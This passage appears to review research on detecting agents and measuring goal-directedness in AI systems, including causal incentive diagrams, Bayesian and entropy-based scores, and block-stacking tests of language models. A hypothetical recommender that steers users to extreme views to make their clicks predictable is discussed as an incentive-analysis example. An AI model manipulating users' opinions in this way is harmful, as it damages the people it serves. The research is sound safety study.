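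In one of their posts on causality and AI safety, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish systems by how quickly they adapt. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. They borrow Dennett's ranking, in which some creatures adapt only by evolution, others by experience, others by planning and others by learning from one another. To measure how quickly a system adapts, they suggest making changes on different timescales.

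In a long critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that a thermostat together with its creation process is a strange sort of object, since most people think of agents as physical systems. A more serious problem is that the creation process may be over. If a company designed a thermostat in 1990 and has since closed, nobody will redesign it when somebody alters the heater today. The claim that the combined system is an agent then depends on what the company would have done if heaters had been different in 1990. Knowing that helps explain why the thermostat suits an ordinary heater, but it does not help predict what the thermostat will do with the altered one.

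The same is true of a frozen policy. Training that rewarded finding the pill produced the maze program that followed the floor, and training in a different maze would presumably have produced a different program. But nobody could have predicted from this that the program would miss the pill when the floor became misleading. Before releasing a system, a developer needs to know both what the training process favoured and how the finished policy responds, and a single verdict on both can obscure the difference.

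Including the creation process also means that identical objects can be classified differently. A rock that rolled into a pipe by chance doesn't count as an agent, because it has no maker who would have shaped it differently for a wider pipe. If a plumber had carved the same rock to fit, the rock and the plumber together would count as an agent.

### Correcting a mistaken diagram

AI safety researchers sometimes draw a diagram of an AI system's decisions and utilities to work out what the system has an incentive to influence. If they label the wrong parts as agents, their conclusion may be wrong too. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with *actor-critic*, a common reinforcement learning design.

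The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. If the critic estimates 3 for left and 7 for right, the actor goes right. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, here 7. The critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the actual reward. If the reward turns out to be 1, the critic's utility is −(1 − 7)² = −36, so a lower estimate would have given it higher utility.

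The actor and critic together learn to collect reward. Someone who assumes that the actor only follows instructions might draw a diagram with the critic as the sole agent. Neither the state nor the reward would then lie on the path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so someone using the standard method of analysis would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence either of them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had questioned this kind of analysis because of such cases.

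The algorithms give a different diagram. If the experimenter changes what going right leads to but holds the critic's estimates at 3 for left and 7 for right, the actor still goes right. If the critic lowers its estimate for right to 1, the actor goes left. The actor's rule therefore responds to the critic's estimates, not directly to the world. Terminal arrows point to both the actor's rule and the critic's rule, and because the actor and the critic have different utilities, the system contains two agents. The analysis method was designed for a single agent, so applying it to this diagram was a mistake. A simpler diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent is also accurate, and it correctly shows an incentive to influence the state and the reward.

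Leventov thinks the best model of a standard actor-critic algorithm has only one agent. He disagrees with Kenton and colleagues less than it appears, since they accept that the number of agents can depend on how much detail a model includes. They rule out the diagram that includes the actor but treats its action as a matter of chance.

Another example is a system that recommends content to users. It might push users towards extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. Everitt and others had earlier proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram for this proposal suggested that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

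Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Developers often train such a model on past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommended content, the click data would change, and so would the predictions, and the system would learn to recommend different things. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations affect people's opinions, which is evidence that it is influencing those opinions to pursue its goal. If the predictions came from some other procedure, the proposal might still be safe. The original diagram looks the same in both cases because it leaves out the mechanisms.

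### Two agents with one goal

The method can also miscount agents. Kenton and colleagues describe an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share a single utility. The person knows what they want, but the robot must infer it from what the person does. Each makes two decisions. Algorithm 1 finds the right arrows. Algorithm 2 then groups decisions by the utilities they share, so it assigns all four decisions to one agent instead of two.

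This case violates the assumption that each connected group belongs to a single agent. The assumption rules out an important case, because one aim of AI safety research is to build robots that share their users' goals. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version of the algorithm might separate the person from the robot by considering what each one remembers. The two have different information, and the current algorithm doesn't use that difference when it assigns decisions to agents.

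The method misses an agent whose action affects its own utility only through other agents' reactions to its policy. For example, a teacher may enjoy teaching pupils who work hard, while her marks matter only to the pupils. Once they have done their work, the marks she gives make no difference to her. But if the pupils know that she marks strictly, they may work harder, so her marking policy affects what she cares about. Algorithm 2 would label her marking as a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues give an abstract case of this kind and leave it as an open problem.

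### Adapting a policy or following one mapping

All of these verdicts depend on whether a system's policy changes. But a policy that covers every possible history never changes. Such a policy for the plumber, for example, already includes what to do after hearing that the pipes are wider. Whether a system adapts may therefore depend on how somebody describes it.

Consider a device that repeatedly pulls one of two levers. It chooses the first lever at random. After a win it pulls the same lever again, and after a loss it switches. Suppose the left lever pays out 90 per cent of the time and the right lever 10 per cent. The device pulls left on the second round if it started on the left and won, or if it started on the right and lost. The probability of this is

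0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9

The probability of pulling left stays at 0.9 on every later round. If somebody swaps the payouts, it is 0.1 on these rounds, and if both levers pay out equally often, it is 0.5, however often that is. The device's choices therefore respond to a lasting change in what the levers do, and they stop responding when the choice of lever makes no difference. On this description the device passes both tests for a terminal arrow, so it is an agent that cares about winning, even though it needs to remember only which lever to pull next.

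Kenton and colleagues deal with repeated choices like these in an appendix. They start with a diagram of two rounds, in which the rule for the second round depends on what happened in the first. They then remove the events of the first round and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, which leaves a direct arrow from the payouts to the rule.

But we can also say that the device has a single rule, which is to stay after a win and switch after a loss, with the last result as one of its inputs. This rule is the same on every round, whatever the levers pay. Under this description, there is no arrow from the payouts to the rule, so the device is not an agent. The device would behave the same way under both descriptions. They differ only in whether the last result is an input to the rule or an experience that changed it.

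*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a policy as covering the whole history and usually does not distinguish an agent from its policy. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) instead divides an agent into an internal state, which it updates, and a policy that chooses an action from the current state. The lever device's state is the lever it will pull next, and its policy is to pull that lever. This policy never changes either, because all the learning happens in the state. The definition in *Discovering Agents* needs the narrower sense, in which a policy is the rule in force during one round.

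A system with a fixed mapping can still be an agent. People, including the plumber, have fixed mappings. Kenton and colleagues regard people as clear examples of agents, partly because it is so easy to tell them about changes.

A system's behaviour can change from round to round without the system adapting. Suppose we divide a thermostat's day into hours and treat the number of minutes the heater runs each hour as its action. If a window is open all day, the heater might run for 40 minutes in each hour instead of 20. The hourly action has responded to a lasting change in what heating achieves, but the thermostat's switch works exactly as before.

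The requirement that the response stop when the action has no effect excludes the thermostat. If another system controls the room's temperature, the heater makes no difference, but the thermostat still responds to the temperature. It leaves the heater on for the whole hour at 60 degrees and off at 75. A person who knew that the heater had no effect would have no reason to vary its use.

A mouse that only follows the smell of cheese fails for the same reason. It turns left more often when the cheese is more often on the left, even on the moving floor, where turning left achieves nothing. If the ice usually sends it to the wrong side, it still heads towards the smell, much as Hershberger's chicks kept running towards food that moved away as they approached.

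One could therefore restate the definition without mentioning a change of policy: a system is an agent if, in its full mapping, later outputs depend in a suitable way on earlier evidence about what its outputs lead to. A thermostat connected to a heater that cools the room receives such evidence when the temperature drops while the heater is on, but it doesn't use it. The lever device does, though crudely. On this version, adapting to new consequences is a special kind of response to inputs. It is still difficult to say which inputs count as evidence about consequences and which are ordinary cues, like the smell of cheese.

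### Dividing a life into rounds

Ryan Carey raised a version of this difficulty in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work. He thought the definition worked well once somebody had separated the object-level variables from the mechanisms. To apply it to a physical system, one would also have to know what counts as a policy, and he doubted that such questions had objectively right answers. In his view, the definition mainly makes clear how hard it is to identify agents.

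Everitt replied that the appendix on repeated choices provides a natural division. If an experimenter knows the object-level variables of a repeated game, the mechanisms are whatever stays the same within a round and can change between rounds. This works well for laboratory trials and for training in a simulator, where rounds have a definite beginning and end. Most of life is not divided into such rounds. If a plumber learns halfway through a job that the next pipe is wider, an observer could say she has adapted her policy or is still carrying out the policy she arrived with.

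Leventov also criticizes Kenton and colleagues' method for treating mechanisms as fixed within a round. People can reconsider their whole approach after one event, and others plan for this. For example, a shopkeeper may refuse to cheat even one customer because being discovered could change how that customer deals with the shop from then on. A model without arrows from events to decision rules would leave out the shopkeeper's reason. One could add shorter rounds, but the experimenter would then have to decide how short to make them.

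*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents its algorithms as a precise experimental process that can help assess whether a system contains an agent. In a later discussion, Everitt, a co-author, said that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He thought the main value of the work was to clarify concepts, because an experiment possible in principle can make an argument more exact even if nobody carries it out. This weaker claim is easier to defend. The actor-critic example, for instance, needed only a thought experiment.

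### Learning within one conversation

Large language models are a good test of the verdict on frozen policies. Developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it, but its answers still depend on its *context*, which contains the conversation so far. If a user tells it that a heater has started cooling the room, it can recommend switching the heater off. MacDermott and colleagues put language models at the highest of Dennett's levels, among creatures that learn from others, partly because users can teach them things in a prompt.

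*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* builds on the definition in *Discovering Agents* and distinguishes several kinds of adaptation. A thermostat has none, while a language model has "contextual" adaptation because it adjusts to the conversation without changing its parameters. Some robotic grippers go further and update their parameters after a failed grasp, and people can abandon one strategy for another. On this account, a system can adapt even when its parameters are frozen. This need not contradict *Discovering Agents*, which says only that a learned policy is not an agent "in general".

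Whether a frozen language model adapts depends on what counts as a round. Suppose a model controls a heater through software, and somebody has secretly reversed the heater. The model turns the heating on, and the next two readings show the room getting colder. If the model then turns the heating off because of those readings, it has adapted, provided each command counts as a round. But if each round is a new conversation and nothing carries over from the old one, the model will start by turning the heating on every time, however many rooms it has cooled. The parameters are the same in both cases, so calling the model an agent, or denying that it is one, would be misleading without saying what it carries from one round to the next.

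By Everitt's standard, a model that discovers the reversed heater during a conversation has a better claim to be a proper agent than the thermostat, because nobody has to retrain or redesign the model. The model got its ability to learn this way from training, much as people got theirs from evolution, which Everitt does not treat as disqualifying.

Reversing the heater without telling the model tests whether it can learn from results. If the experimenter announces the reversal, the test is instead whether the model can use a description of the change, and its training data may have contained many similar descriptions. The experimenter should also disconnect the heater, let the model discover this, and check whether its commands still follow the temperature. If they do, the model may be treating the temperature as a cue, as the thermostat does, or it may be following an instruction to issue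 the commands regardless of their effect.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adds two requirements that Algorithm 1 lacks. First, a change in behaviour should maintain or improve the system's performance, so a model that responded to the cooling room by requesting more heat would not qualify. An experimenter can check this by watching what the system does. Second, the system should be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This requirement concerns what is inside the system, and the lever device gives reason to doubt that adaptation alone can establish it, because the device stores only which lever comes next.

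## Measuring how well a goal explains the responses

The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* give a yes or no answer, but some systems, such as the lever device, seem to be agents only to a degree. Other researchers have therefore proposed measures that score how well a goal explains a system's behaviour compared with some alternative. The choice of alternative greatly affects the score.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

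To decide whether to describe a system as a device or as an agent, Orseau and colleagues treat the two descriptions as rival hypotheses. An observer calculates how probable the observed outputs were under each hypothesis, given the inputs. If both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the likelihood of the outputs if the system is an agent and D is their likelihood if it is a device.

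In the grid with the triangle and the four balloons, a device's next move depends on its context, meaning its last move and what is in the square ahead. The observer doesn't know the rule in advance and has to learn it separately for each context. The likelihood is

D = 3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!, multiplied over all the contexts visited

Here n is the number of visits to a context, and n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of times the triangle made each of the four moves there. On the first visit, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move, that move has a probability of 2/5 on the second visit and 3/6 on the third.

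For the agent hypothesis, the observer works out the best moves towards each balloon. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a mistake. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. If there is always exactly one best move, and k of the T moves were best for a particular balloon, the likelihood for that balloon is

1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)^(T − k)

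where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. A is the average over the four balloons. (When several moves tie for best, they share the probability.)

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the blue balloon. The likelihood for that balloon is 1/11, so A is at least 1/11 × 1/4, or about 0.023. Suppose also that the triangle met five contexts twice each and made the same move both times in each one. Every context contributes 3! × 2!/5! = 0.1, so D is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 99.96 per cent. It is this high because a single goal accounts for all ten moves, whereas the observer has to learn the device's rule separately for each of the five contexts.

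### What the grid experiments found

Orseau and colleagues applied the method to several paths through the grid. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of 2.3 means the likelihoods differ by a factor of ten.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
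| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took an indirect route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The triangle still counted as an agent because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule explained the route even less well. A rule about turning explained the wall-following triangle's path much better than any of the four goals did, though the triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls.

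The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only because the researchers gave the agent a 1/(t + 1) chance of switching goals at step t. Without this allowance, the agent's figure was 92.1, worse than the device's 64.5. A person who sets out for the post office and then remembers an appointment could fail a test that lacked this allowance.

The method gave the random path a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device. But both explanations fit the path poorly, since guessing each move with a probability of 1/4 would have given a figure of 138.6, better than either. The method divides all the probability between the two hypotheses, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other fit worse.

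### How much the observer decides

The grid allows only four goals and a limited class of rules. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting devices so that shorter programs count for more, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. Goals can be weighted the same way. This approach seems to suit a system such as the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, and in that sense it only reacts. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but its goal is simply to win at Go.

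This weighting limits the advantage of naming a goal, however long one watches. "Work out the best move for winning at Go and make it" is also a short program, so it belongs on the list of devices. Describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more to the description than the fixed length of a general planning program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against devices that plan. But if agents can plan without this penalty, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, so that a 10-bit goal would get as little weight as a 20-bit device.

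These adjustments are reasonable, but the system being judged does not determine them. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### When there is little to compress

Kenton and colleagues treat this method as defining an agent by how much a goal can compress a description of its behaviour. They object that a goal can't shorten a description that is already very short, such as one of a system that chooses once between two actions.

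Suppose a mouse goes right every time, the cheese is always on the right, and cheese is the only goal the observer considers. After n trials with two possible actions, the formulas give a likelihood of 1/(n + 1) under both hypotheses, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half for any number of trials.

One can reply that the number of possible behaviours depends on the inputs as well as the actions. Suppose the mouse chooses ten times in each of ten rooms and always goes to the cheese, which is on the left in some rooms and on the right in others. A device that has to learn a separate response for each room has a likelihood of (1/11)¹⁰, or about one in 26 billion, while the agent's is 1/101. The mouse still has only two actions, but the goal now replaces a list of ten responses.

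This reply depends on how the observer describes the inputs. If the input is the side the cheese is on, rather than the room, a device needs only two responses. With fifty trials on each side, the odds in favour of an agent fall to about 26 to 1. The objection therefore holds for a choice in fixed circumstances but weakens as the circumstances vary. Kenton and colleagues' experiments deal with a single choice in a similar way, by changing the ice and the cheese.

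### When success is an accident

Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent. One can construct such a case in the grid. Imagine a puck that is already sliding along a row and hits a balloon after ten more squares. Nine of its moves have an empty square ahead and the last has the balloon ahead, so

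D = (3! × 9!/12!) × 1/4 = 0.0011

All ten moves are the only best moves towards the balloon, so A is again at least 0.023. The odds are at least 20 to 1 that the puck is an agent, although it would have slid the same way wherever the balloon had been. (With a hundred possible goals instead of four, and only this one fitting the moves, A would be about 0.0009 and the device would be slightly more probable.)

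One could reply that the observer should gather more varied data. The formulas allow an experimenter to move the balloon behind the puck and slide the puck again. The puck would then move away from the balloon, and the agent hypothesis would lose nearly all of its probability unless another goal lay ahead. This is a good reply, but it concedes the main point, because the choice of experiments, rather than the formulas, then exposes the accident.

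The method uses only inputs that occurred. An observer can use the more probable hypothesis to predict responses to other inputs, but those predictions do not affect the score. In the grid, the experimenters could make the triangle follow any path, so the triangle needed no policy of its own to be classified as an agent.

### Comparing a goal with chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random behaviour instead of a rule. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the calculation has four steps:

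1. Choose which of the system's outputs to treat as decisions, and choose a possible goal, expressed as a utility for each outcome.
2. For every level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual decisions, using the average logarithm of the probability it gives them.
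4. Subtract the average for a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

For a single decision, the policies in the second step give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose badly.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The score is

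(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The score is the average evidence per trial for the goal over chance. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. Each trial with the first mouse doubles the odds in favour of the goal, so ten trials multiply them by 1,024. With a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, ten trials typically multiply the odds by only about seven.

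A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal of getting the cheese predicts consistent failure as well as it predicts consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can instead be made negative when a system does worse than chance.

Comparing responses with chance is easier than comparing them with every possible rule, but a high score then rules out only luck, and simple devices can still score well. For example, an automatic door that opens exactly when somebody approaches gets the highest possible score for the goal of being open when needed and closed otherwise.

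### Goals a system can't affect, and goals along the way

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this settles whether such a system is goal-directed. They argue that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and that every behaviour is equally goal-directed because zero is then the highest possible score. They also describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and think that whether it counts as goal-directed depends on how one models its choices.

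The formula handles both cases if the goal is only the final outcome. When every policy achieves the same utility, the only policy left in the second step is the random one, and the score is zero. A score of zero means the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal, which seems right for a mouse that cannot avoid the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger case when they add a second mouse. If the two compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and a model with a single agent in a fixed environment leaves this out. Models with several agents exist, but they quickly become too large to solve.

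Another theorem is that a system scores at least as high for an earlier outcome as for a later one if its actions can affect the later outcome only through the earlier one. This holds when every possible utility function over each outcome is considered. For instance, anything directed towards next week's state of the world must also appear directed towards tomorrow's. An observer therefore need not follow a system for years to find signs of a distant goal. However, this also means that the measure can't separate ends from means in the way terminal arrows are supposed to.

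If the observer has no goal in mind, a program can search a large class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The class has to exclude goals about the system's own outputs, because otherwise every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

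### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent up an extra square with a probability of 0.3. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each cliff square, and loses 1 for every other square.

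In one experiment, they mixed random moves into a good policy. They scored each mixture for the real goal, and then for the best goal the search could find:

| Share of random moves | Real goal | Best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Scores are higher here than for the mouse because each run contains many decisions. They fall as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But 2.4 is a surprisingly low score for a policy that makes only a tenth of its moves at random, since perfect policies in the other experiment scored between 16.8 and 37.8. This is probably because the measure assumes that a competent agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues model agents as making mistakes at a constant rate, so their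 method would probably rate this policy as much more agent-like.

In the other experiment, every policy was optimal but the goal grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal | Real goal | Best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, so the scores for the real goal mostly fell, though the last one rose slightly. The scores in the right-hand column stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and reaching only those is harder to do by accident. The search can miss the best goal, so its results are lower bounds. This would explain why it found only 34.3 in the first row when the real goal scored 37.8.

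### One policy with several scores

The measure averages over the inputs a policy receives in its environment. These can include inputs that nobody has observed yet, but an input that would never arise doesn't affect the score. The same policy can therefore score differently in different environments.

The maze program that followed the floor is a good example. Suppose a program always goes to the side the floor indicates, and the observer scores it for reaching the pill:

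| Mazes in which the floor matches the pill | Score for reaching the pill |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |

The program's policy is the same in every row. In the ordinary mazes, it scores as high as a program that really goes for the pill. If the floor indicated the wrong side every time, the score would return to 0.69, because the program would appear to avoid the pill.

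MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and give a more extreme case. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the world, where they face different decisions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying the measure after interventions, like those in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit, but they leave this for later work.

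They also note that calculating the score requires being able to run different policies in the environment, and may take too long in large environments. If the observer doesn't measure what the system really pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. They therefore recommend treating the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about goal-directedness, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

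### Comparing a language model with its own abilities

A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a skilful one, but it gets a lower score from MacDermott and colleagues' measure. To separate ability from effort, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the abilities it has for a given goal:

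goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means a system did as well as it could, even if it did the task badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The experiments took place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A language model could pick up, stack and measure the blocks by typing commands. Measurements contained random errors of about 10 per cent, but the model could repeat them as often as it liked. There were four main tasks:

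- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible, and state the answer.
- Do the same but actually build the towers, although one action in five might go wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Build two nearly equal towers without being told the heights.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded their true combined height.

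With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest average 17.5. Suppose the simulation shows that a model measures well enough to average 17.25, but its towers average 16.8. Its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.25 − 15) = 0.8.

### What the block experiments found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and running each version 30 times. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference was within the margin of error.

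The clearest sign was that every model measured each block fewer times when it had a tower to build than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Measuring less would have been sensible if the models had still chosen the right blocks, but most did not.

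The scores differed from ordinary measures of performance. No model built the two towers perfectly when actions could go wrong, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o carried out a given plan almost perfectly but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down gave a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its performance remained well below its estimated ability.

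Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, distinct from how capable it is. The consistent order supports this, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and they say a firm conclusion would need hundreds of tasks in many fields. The models were from early 2025 and lacked the extended reasoning of many later ones. The researchers tried some reasoning models but left them out because these models often made up the environment's replies.

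A low score can also have causes other than lack of effort. A model might not understand how to combine the parts of a task, although the transcripts suggest that the models nearly always did. Long conversations might also make a model less accurate, but when the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, the results were generally better than on the whole task. A competing goal is harder to rule out. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim, which the score doesn't cover, instead of the one in the prompt.

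Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle the claim that a stone craves cheese, because it accounts for the stone's lack of ability. A stone can do no better than its random baseline, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems sensible.

Of the three measures, this one depends most on varying the inputs. A record of one tower would not show that a model can measure more carefully. The researchers learned this by giving it a different task. But they observed every response they used, and simulated only the result the model would have achieved by using its abilities fully. Orseau and colleagues' method needs just one trajectory, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure covers whatever inputs the policy would meet in its environment. None of the three depends on how the system would respond to inputs outside the situations under study.

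### A useless key

Later work has varied the situations more deliberately. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, which it could see in full. It chose worse moves in larger grids and in those with more walls, but we can't tell from this alone whether it lacked ability or a goal.

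The researchers then changed each grid without making it harder. They reflected it, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so its success did not depend on accidental features such as which side the goal was usually on.

Adding a key did make a difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the model collected a useless key on one of them in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. The runs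 with the locked door could not have revealed this tendency, because the model needed the key to reach the goal.

They also considered whether the model's mistakes might be reasonable given its internal picture of the grid. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and got a blurred map that usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to this map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from lacking the goal.

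This is a promising way to separate belief from desire, but 58 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good, so a wrong move has a fair chance of suiting a slightly different map by luck. Over all moves, the reconstructed map matched the model's choices slightly less well than the real grid did, at about 83 per cent against 87. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if the alteration covered every layer at once, so it remains uncertain whether the model was using the reconstructed map.

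## Can a goal be read off the responses?

McGregor and colleagues find that even an observer who knows the complete policy can describe any system as pursuing some goal, including systems that seem to have none. So although the measures in the last section all use a limited set of responses, a lack of data may not fully explain their uncertain results.

### A goal and a believed world

A goal alone does not predict behaviour. A plumber who wants to stop the water will fit a plug if she believes it will hold, and look for something else if she doesn't. McGregor and colleagues therefore attribute a goal and a set of beliefs together, using an object they call a *teleo-environment* (from *telos*, Greek for "end" or "purpose").

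A teleo-environment is a transducer that exchanges inputs and outputs with the system. At each step it also produces a second signal, hidden from the system, that indicates whether success has occurred. The goal is for success to occur at least once.

A castaway who throws messages in bottles into the sea is in a similar position. He wants somebody to find at least one, but he never learns whether anybody has. So it makes sense for him to keep throwing bottles, even if a ship has already picked up the first.

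A policy is *optimal* for a teleo-environment if no other policy gives a higher probability of success. An observer may describe a system with such a policy as believing that it is in that environment and wanting to succeed there. McGregor and colleagues call this a permissible attribution. The environment need not resemble the real one, because agents can be mistaken. For example, a woman who searches her coat for keys she left at work is acting optimally for a world in which the keys are probably in her coat.

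### The robot that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1

Every policy has at least one permissible attribution. In a world where success never occurs, every policy is optimal because they all have zero probability of success. An observer could say that the rock in the pipe believes it is in such a world and has nothing to gain by moving. This attribution doesn't help predict what the rock will do, because it would fit any other behaviour just as well.

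An attribution is more informative if the system's policy is the only optimal one, because an observer could then work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy has an attribution of this kind if and only if it is deterministic.

Their proof gives a recipe for constructing the attribution. Consider a robot that can sense whether a light is on. It outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, whatever the light does. Suppose the robot believes that the light goes on and off at random. It also believes that each output that continues the sequence brings a one-half chance of success, and that success becomes impossible after the first output that breaks the sequence. The probability of at least one success is then as follows:

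| First output that breaks the sequence | Chances of success before that | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3rd | 2 | 3/4 |
| 11th | 10 | 1,023/1,024 |
| None | Unlimited | 1 |

Only a policy that never breaks the sequence is certain to succeed, so the robot is a perfect agent for this goal even though its behaviour looks pointless.

Two details of the recipe matter. The chance of success at each step has to be less than 1. If the first correct output guaranteed success, the robot could do anything afterwards and still be optimal. (McGregor and colleagues use a chance of three-quarters, but any value between 0 and 1 would do.)

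The robot must also regard every sequence of inputs as possible. Suppose a rival behaves the same way, except that its fourth output is wrong if the light was on at each of the first three steps, which happens with probability 1/8. By then the rival has had three chances to succeed and has missed them all with probability 1/8, so it fails with probability 1/64. If the robot believed that the light never came on three times running, the rival would be equally good. The believed world singles out one policy only if the response to every input affects success there, including inputs the robot may never actually receive.

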